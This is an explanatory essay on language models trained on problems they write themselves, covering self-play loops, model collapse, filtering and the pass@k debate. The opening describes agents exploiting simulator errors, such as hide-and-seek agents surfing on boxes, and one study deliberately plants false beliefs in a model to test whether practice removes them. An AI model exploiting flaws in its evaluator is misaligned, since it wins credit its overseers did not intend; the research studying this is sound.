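A surprising move that wins in Go is a good move because the rules are exact, but in a learned model of the world, such a move may work only because the model is wrong. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents exploited this kind of error when they surfed on boxes. Agents can exploit errors without looking for them, just by choosing the plan with the highest estimated score. Suppose 100 plans would each really score 50, but the simulator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. On average, the chosen plan will seem to score about 75. With 10,000 plans, it will seem to score more than 88. Its true score is still 50, so searching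 more plans widens the gap between the estimated and true scores.

Checking plans in the real world exposes these errors and provides data for correcting the simulator. Silver and Sutton's "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened, serve the same purpose. Every such check is an observation, though a good simulator can greatly reduce the number of observations a learner needs.

### When can practice correct a false belief?

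In self-play, errors can also come from the learner. In a November 2026 study, Chauhan and colleagues tested which of several false beliefs practice could remove. For one of these, they taught a model to read "at most 7" as "less than 7".

In each round, the researchers asked a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, for 3,000 programming problems. The official answers came from running the model's own programs. The model then tried each problem eight times and trained only on problems it had solved between one and seven times, because the rest were too easy or too hard.

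Two of the beliefs were mistakes the model already made about the programming language Python. It predicted that Python rounds 54.5 to 55, but Python rounds such ties to the nearest even number, which gives 54. It also predicted that whole-number division drops the fraction, so that −7 divided by 2 gives −3, but Python rounds down to −4. The table shows how often the model's answers followed each false belief, in two runs of three rounds. The last column is for models that practised only on unrelated problems.

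| False belief | Before | After practice | After unrelated practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54.5 rounds to 55 | 61%, 62% | 4%, 4% | 37%, 56% |
| Division drops the fraction | 41%, 42% | 10%, 6% | 33%, 39% |
| "At most 7" means "less than 7" | 92%, 91% | 81%, 81% | 91%, 91% |

Practice almost eliminated the mistake about rounding, because running a program shows what Python does. It did not teach the model what "at most" means, because the model's programs contained the same mistake about the phrase. In the three rounds that Chauhan and colleagues checked, the official answer had this mistake in all 1,302 problems they could test. The small drop in the last row occurred because the model shifted to other wrong answers.

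Correct answers from an unaffected model helped with "at most", but they were not always enough. The researchers had also taught the model to count from zero, so that it almost always gave the third smallest number when asked for the second. In the first round of one run, the official answer was right for 395 of the 428 problems they could check, but the model hardly ever matched it, and only one problem passed the filter. After six rounds, the model still made the mistake 96% of the time.

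Correcting the model's handling of "at most" also created a new error. By the sixth round of the best run, the model was right 88% of the time when the list included the limit. But when the limit was missing, the model increasingly counted the next number above it, once including 17 among the prices that were "at most 16". Its counts for these lists were too high 46% of the time, up from 7% before practice. The model had written almost no problems of this kind, so it had barely practiced on cases where the new rule failed. When the researchers asked it for such problems, none of the 2,061 they could check left out the limit. The model sometimes changed the question instead, for instance by adding that the limit "does not count".

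The experiment used one small model and short training runs, and the beliefs that were hardest to correct were artificial. The unaffected model was a copy from before the researchers planted the mistakes, which made it an unusually good source of answers. Still, the results for Python and "at most" clearly differed. Practice could correct a belief about how a computer behaves because the computer's output could show that the belief was wrong, but nothing in the training loop showed what people mean by a phrase.

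### How few observations would be enough?

Someone who expects AI to advance quickly can accept all this and still argue that a fast reasoner may need very few observations. Yudkowsky warned against relying on some facts being slow to learn, even for a very fast mind. A yes-or-no observation can at best halve the number of possibilities, so 20 well-chosen ones are enough to find the right explanation among a million. People may need many more because they choose their experiments badly or miss what the results imply.

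A puzzle with a lamp and 100 switches shows how far thinking can replace observation. The lamp lights up when an odd number of the switches in a secret group are on. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible groups, and each test reveals only whether the lamp is on, so no learner can be sure of identifying the group in fewer than 100 tests, however fast it thinks. A learner that remembers every result can usually do it with 100 random tests or a few more, by solving simple equations. Finzi and colleagues cite a proof by Ran Raz that with too little memory, the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of switches. Better thinking can therefore greatly reduce the number of observations needed, but not below a minimum set by how much the learner doesn't know.

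The minimum amount of observation needed varies between subjects. The boiling points of related compounds follow patterns, so a few measurements may be enough to predict many more. Laws and customs are more arbitrary, so knowing one country's deadline for an appeal gives little idea of another's.

Experiments with learning programs support part of the reply. Larger versions of Dreamer 3 needed less data to learn, and Dreamer 4 found diamonds with about a hundredth of the data that an earlier OpenAI agent used. GPT-6 Astra also needed few actions to solve the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but it had already learned from an enormous amount of human text. Its result is therefore little evidence of how many observations a program would need if it started with only self-play.

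Some observations also take a fixed amount of time. A program might design the best possible trial to test whether a drug prevents cancer from returning within five years, but the trial would still take five years. A blood test might give an earlier answer, but only after researchers had followed enough patients to find out whether it predicts the cancer's return.

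## Language models that set their own problems

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models on problems that the models write themselves. The groups use quick checks, such as running a short program, which takes a fraction of a second, unlike a drug trial. The problem-setter plays the role that the opponent played in AlphaGo Zero.

There are two roles, proposer and solver, which one model or two copies of it can play. Each round follows the same steps:

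1. The proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. A filter discards unsuitable ones, and a verifier, or some substitute for one, settles the right answers.
3. The solver tries each remaining problem several times.
4. The solver earns a reward for right answers, and the proposer earns one for problems of suitable difficulty.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights, and the next round starts with a changed proposer and solver.

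As the solver improves, old problems become too easy for the proposer to be rewarded for them, so it has to write harder ones. In principle, this creates a curriculum without a human setting the problems.

### Alice and Bob

The loop of setting and solving problems predates today's language models. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017), Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues gave one simulated agent two controllers, Alice and Bob. Alice moves around and changes things, then stops. Bob has to put everything back or, in environments that can be reset, repeat what Alice did. Alice sets each task by doing it, which is meant to rule out impossible tasks.

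If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, the rewards are

Bob's reward = −γ × t_B

Alice's reward = γ × max(0, t_B − t_A)

where γ is a constant that sets the scale. If Bob fails, t_B counts as all the steps that were left. With γ at 1 and a limit of 30 steps for both together, some possible results are:

| Alice's steps | Bob's result | Alice's reward | Bob's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Succeeds in 5 steps | 0 | −5 |
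| 5 | Succeeds in 9 steps | 4 | −9 |
| 5 | Fails | 20 | −25 |
| 12 | Fails | 6 | −18 |

Alice earns the most reward by setting the shortest task that Bob can't yet do. Once Bob learns it, Alice has to find another. Sukhbaatar and colleagues argue that in a small, predictable world this process can settle only when Bob can take the fastest route from any situation to any other.

They tested the idea in a corridor with 25 positions. An Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because she rarely went far. When Alice could learn, she began with short walks and lengthened them, and Bob eventually did as well as an agent given a bonus for exploring. In a maze with a key, a door and a light, practice with Alice also let Bob learn to reach a flag in fewer attempts, though that count leaves out the practice itself.

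### Absolute Zero

Alice could set only tasks that one small world allowed. A language model can write a problem about anything it can describe, but then something has to check the answer. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used the programming language Python. Every problem in their system consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out whichever part is missing. Take a program that squares a number and adds 1:

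| Kind of problem | What the solver sees | What it must find | How Python checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | The program and the input 3 | The output, 10 | Compares the answer with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and the output 10 | An input that produces 10 | Runs the program on the answer, so 3 and −3 both pass |
| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, with a short description | A program that fits them | Runs the answer on further examples that the solver has not seen |

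Before the solver sees a problem, the system runs the program twice in Python. It rejects any program that crashes, uses certain risky software packages or gives different outputs in the two runs. The proposer is given a few earlier problems and told to write something different.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. For a valid problem, the proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

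reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, its success rate s is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. The reward would be 0.875 for one success and 0.5 for four, but zero if the solver failed every time or succeeded every time.

Under this formula, the proposer earns the most on average from problems that the solver gets right about 26% of the time, or roughly two attempts in eight. If the solver's chance of success is p, the proposer's average reward with eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where the second term removes the cases in which every attempt fails. This average peaks at 0.65. A problem with a 1% chance of success earns only 0.07 on average, because the solver usually fails all eight attempts, and one with a 90% chance earns 0.10.

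Zhao and colleagues call this training with "zero data", where "zero" refers to the problems and answers in this last stage of training. It starts from a pretrained model, which in their main experiments was a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The loop received one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, though the model could have started without it. People had also designed Python and chosen the three kinds of problem.

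The scores below average the results on tests of programming and mathematics, in percent:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 39.8 | 46.8 | 7.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Larger Coder models gained more, and the smallest seemed to stop improving on problems like those in its training after about 200 steps. Skill also carried over from code to mathematics. The mid-sized Coder model's mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1% after it practised only on programs.

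Zhao and colleagues emphasise that this model beat Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best comparable system trained on human-written problems, by 1.8 points. Much of that lead seems to come from the choice of starting model. Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 and scored 48.6% after training on 57,000 human problems. Absolute Zero reached 46.8% from the same starting point. On Llama, a system trained on human problems also did slightly better. With the same starting model, then, self-written problems worked almost as well as human ones.

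Most of the gain also didn't depend on teaching the proposer to set good problems. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer unrewarded, the ordinary 7-billion-weight model still reached 45.4%, which accounts for 5.6 of the 7.0 points gained. A pretrained model could apparently already write useful exercises when asked.

### Bugs and majority votes

Real software projects offer a richer set of problems than short programs do. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), Wei and colleagues at Meta had one model plant bugs in such projects and repair them. To plant a bug, the model changes the code so that some tests fail, then weakens the tests so that they no longer reveal the bug. To repair it, the model is given what the original tests require and has to make them pass again. A failed repair can become a new, more complicated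 bug.

Self-play raised the score of a model with 32 billion weights by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and by 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also did better than training on problems that people had described. Existing tests make a good verifier, but people had written the projects the model practised on, so self-play still relied on a large amount of human work.

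Most mathematics problems in ordinary language come with no program or test to check the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a model's most common answer as correct. It starts with two copies of a model, a proposer that writes questions and a solver that answers them, and trains them in turn. If six of the solver's ten attempts at a question give the answer 12, the solver is rewarded for answering 12. The proposer gets the highest reward when half the attempts give the most common answer, and a lower reward when its question shares many phrases with others in the same batch.

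Huang and colleagues reported gains of 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning on Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights. General reasoning improved by 3.81 and 3.65 points on two other models after three rounds.

Training on the majority answer helps only while that answer is usually right, as with DeepSeek-R1-Zero's most common answers. If a question has two plausible answers and the solver makes nine attempts, each with a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 73% of the time. If the chance falls to 40%, the majority is right only 27% of the time. The proposer is meant to push the solver towards questions like these. VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* reports that the accuracy of R-Zero's majority answers fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. Huang told the site that the work was a proof of concept.

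### Model collapse and filtering

Any system that trains on its own output also risks model collapse, in which each generation loses some of what the last one had learned. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text to replace them, trained the next model on that text and repeated the process. The models lost rare material first and eventually produced nonsense. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

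Random sampling explains the first losses of information when each model learns from text written by the one before. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If none does, the next model has no way to learn about it.

Keeping a tenth of the original text in every generation made the damage much smaller. Shumailov and colleagues had mostly replaced the earlier data with each generation's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues avoided collapse by adding the output to the earlier data instead.

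*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that filtering can also help, even when the filter makes some mistakes. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right. A filter that keeps 95% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones produces a set that is 93% right, so the next model can learn from better data than the previous model wrote. If the filter instead keeps 60% of the wrong answers, the set is only 51% right. However, no filter can restore the rare disease, because it can only choose from what the model wrote. Filtering therefore protects against errors much better than against a loss of variety.

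### Broken questions

Proposer-and-solver loops still stall even though they filter their data. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base for ten rounds. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2% to 49.1% in the third round, then fell to 34.6% by the tenth.

One cause was that the proposer increasingly wrote questions with no proper answer, for example because a condition was missing or two assumptions contradicted each other. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, judged 76.5% of the questions valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero's filter, which keeps questions on which 30% to 80% of the solver's answers agree, made this worse. Only 27.6% of the questions it kept in the fifth round were valid. Broken questions presumably pass the filter because they produce scattered answers, as hard questions do.

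To test whether these questions did harm, Li and colleagues trained two models on sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets included the same 766 valid questions. The remaining 507 were left broken in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6 Sol in the other. The model trained on the repaired set reached 49.9%, compared with 46.5% for the model trained on the unrepaired set.

R-Quest is designed to keep the proposer from writing faulty or repetitive questions. It first teaches the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is faulty. During the loop, the proposer loses reward if more than half of the solver's answers are "INVALID". A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch, and the proposer gets no reward if any of them is essentially the same problem. If 10% of the batch is of the same type, a question of that type has about a 43% chance of passing.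 At 30% the chance is 6%, so the proposer has to keep varying its questions.

R-Quest reached its best score, 51.9%, in the tenth round. The loop still collapsed late in the run without the validity check, and declined more gradually without the repetition check. In the tenth round, the majority answer was right for 55% of R-Quest's valid questions, but only 2% of R-Zero's. However, R-Quest depended on a stronger model before the loop began, because GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples used to train the solver to recognise broken questions.

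### Questions that only look new

Repetition is hard to detect because the same problem can be worded very differently. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits may need the same equations as one about the wheels of cars. In R-Zero's fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of a sample of 200 questions, but R-Zero's penalty for shared phrases split the largest type into 22 supposedly different groups.

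Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found that this penalty kept falling during training while real repetition rose. The penalty also covers only the current batch, so a proposer can repeat earlier questions in the next round. R-Diverse stores earlier questions. A separate model turns each new question into a program that would solve it, and the proposer loses reward if this program is too similar to those for the stored questions. The solver also retrains on some old questions. With these changes, R-Diverse kept improving for five rounds, while R-Zero declined after three.

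Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, rewarded the proposer for visiting neglected areas of mathematics. Mishra's system, Prism, sorts about 12,500 existing problems into 128 groups by meaning and counts how often the proposer's questions fall into each. The proposer's reward is

difficulty score × (1 + 5 × e^(−visits to this group / average visits per group))

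The difficulty score peaks at 1 when the solver's answers agree 75% of the time. A question like that earns 6 in a group the proposer has never visited, 2.8 in one it visits with average frequency and 1.2 in one it visits three times as often as that. A question that is much too hard or too easy earns nothing, however unusual it is. Prism beat R-Zero by 3.98 points on the AMC competition and 3.68 on the Minerva test. But its map of mathematics comes from problems that people wrote, so it still needs human data, as Mishra acknowledges.

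A third approach is to look for questions on which different solvers disagree. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) added a round to R-Zero in which the proposer received a higher reward when three solvers, one of them from another model family, gave different answers. This raised the average score on three mathematics tests by 1.34 points over R-Zero.

Small gains like these are difficult to compare, because the starting score itself varies between laboratories. Two teams gave Qwen3-4B-Base the same seven mathematics tests:

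| Training | Average score in R-Diverse's experiments | Average score in R-Quest's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 46.2 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.4 | |
| SPIRAL (self-play at simple games) | 47.0 | |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| R-Diverse | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| R-Quest, best of five rounds | | 51.6 |

R-Zero's gain is 6.5 points in one column and 2.9 in the other, and R-Diverse's is 10.0 and 3.7. The methods rank in the same order in both columns, which is somewhat reassuring, but each team's method ranks first in its own experiments.

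### Which problems to admit

Researchers have often tried to stabilise these loops by improving the rewards. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Survive or Collapse* that controlling which problems enter training matters more. They used Absolute Zero's task of predicting a Python program's output, with and without its gate, which admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice.

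They also compared two rewards for the solver, one for predicting the real output and one for agreeing with itself. Under the second reward, if k of 16 attempts gave the same answer, each of those attempts earned k/16, whether or not the answer was right. To check that quirks of Python were not responsible for the results, they repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language whose programs always produce one whole number.

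| Task | Solver's reward | Accuracy at the start | With the gate | Without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Correct output | 14% | 71% | Below 1% |
| Python | Agreement with itself | 14% | 67% | Below 1% |
| Artificial language | Correct output | 53% | 61% | 50–58% |
| Artificial language | Agreement with itself | 53% | 60–63% | 18–38% |

With the gate, even a solver given no feedback on its correctness improved. Without it, the Python solver rewarded for agreeing with itself reached almost perfect agreement in about 200 steps, but its answers were almost always wrong. The solver rewarded for correct outputs failed because its training filled up with programs whose output varied from run to run, so the reward carried very little information. In the artificial language, which has no such programs, the same solver stayed near its starting level.

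Surprisingly, without the gate, the self-agreeing solver collapsed sooner when the proposer's reward used the real outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner problems, on which the solver could more easily settle on one answer. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous problems.

The researchers then let some faulty programs through the gate. When it admitted just 5% of them, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its real accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate tests still looked normal. Accuracy on problems like those in training collapsed only when the gate admitted 40% of the faulty programs, so anyone watching only the test scores would have noticed the problem late.

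Their solution is a strict gate that rejects faulty questions. R-Zero may have broken down partly because it had no reliable way to do this. R-Quest's model has to learn its validity check, which still let through 14% of broken questions after ten rounds. A gate based on running programs can also miss errors. In the experiment by Chauhan and colleagues, programs that misread "at most 7" still ran normally.

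Pu and colleagues found that even with a strict gate, their stable loops eventually stopped improving because the proposer could invent only so many new problems.

### When new rounds add nothing

A loop can also keep updating its weights after its problems have stopped teaching it anything. In the run by Wang and colleagues in which accuracy peaked in the fourth of 15 rounds, four common warning signs, including the variety of the model's wording, went up and down without revealing the decline. The team therefore devised another. After each round they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how badly it predicts the next round's:

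information gain = average surprise at the new round − average surprise at the previous round

Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the small model assigned to each word or piece of a word. If surprise averages 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new, the gain is 0.3. A gain of zero means the new text is as predictable as the old, so the round has probably added nothing. Like epiplexity, the measure depends on what a limited learner can pick up.

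In the 15-round run, the gain reached zero in the third round, accuracy peaked in the fourth, and the steady decline began in the ninth. Wang and colleagues propose giving more weight to examples with a high gain, and stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. Stopping early avoids the decline but does not improve the model. Broken questions could also distort the measure, since nonsense is hard to predict too.

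The gains from other self-training methods have shrunk just as quickly. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 37.1% to 40.3% in three rounds, and one with 7 billion from 45.3% to 50.6%. Further rounds improved the models little or made them worse.

Material from outside the model may also help. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human examples to guide the proposer. According to Mishra, this delays the plateau but shifts the questions towards the topics that people chose. Molfetta and colleagues' board-game programs were also an outside source, because their search did not depend on the language model's mistakes.

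### New ability or better aim?

Even a loop that never stalled might only make a model more reliable at what it could already do. Yue and colleagues raised this possibility in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of success, then for one problem

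pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt, models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the base models they had started from. With dozens or hundreds, the base models usually caught up and often overtook them. An invented test with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
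| Base model | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model three times as good at A but ended its occasional success at B. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training they studied mostly made a model choose better among solutions it could already produce, and sometimes reduced the range of problems it could solve. By contrast, models that had learned from a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than their base models, even when both were allowed many attempts.

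One objection is that allowing many attempts rewards lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand and found valid reasoning for most of the hard problems they examined. They saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing is much harder. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen and colleagues, 2025) counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct. On the AIME, the trained model then kept its lead at every number of attempts they tried. They used a language model to judge the reasoning, which introduces the judge's errors.

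Others replied that the training had been too short. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other areas. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. It improved most on tasks where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the trained model did little or no better when both were allowed many attempts, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

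The two sides' findings conflict less than their papers' titles suggest. Short training on familiar kinds of problem mainly improves reliability, while longer and more varied training can sometimes extend what a small model can do. The distinction between reliability and new ability is also less clear on long problems such as the ten-step proof, where better odds at each step can raise the chance of success from 1 in 169,000 to about 1 in 3. In practice this is a new ability, even though the base model could in theory have found the same solution, as random typing eventually would with unlimited attempts.

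Neither reply shows that self-written problems can extend a model's abilities, since ProRL did not use self-play. The main results for Absolute Zero, R-Zero and their successors don't show this either, because they measure accuracy on single attempts, which would rise whether or not the model's abilities had been extended.

### How large the experiments were

All these loops are tiny compared with AlphaGo Zero's first run of 4.9 million games. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) reports that R-Zero's first three rounds on the 4-billion-weight model had 3,939, 4,312 and 4,376 questions, fewer than 13,000 in total. An extra round in *Beyond Uncertainty* took about 14 GPU-hours, or less than two hours on eight GPUs. The solver in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* trained for 100 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Apart from the model that repaired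 software, the models had between 1.5 and 14 billion weights.

It is therefore hard to know how far the failures apply to frontier models. A stronger model should write fewer broken questions and give more reliable majority answers, which could let a loop run longer before it stalls. The larger Coder models also gained more from Absolute Zero. But a good proposer keeps setting problems closer to the limit of what its solver can do, where even a strong model's majority answer will often be wrong, so something else needs to check it.

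Yu and colleagues tested variety in larger models by asking several to write 1,000 requests each without examples, then calculating how many distinct kinds of request the results amounted to. The figure was about 12 for DeepSeek-V4 and 11 for GPT-5.5. It was 29 when the researchers instead guided the writing with a whole set of existing examples. They did not train the models in a loop, so the test shows how narrow the first round's questions might be but not whether later rounds would become narrower.
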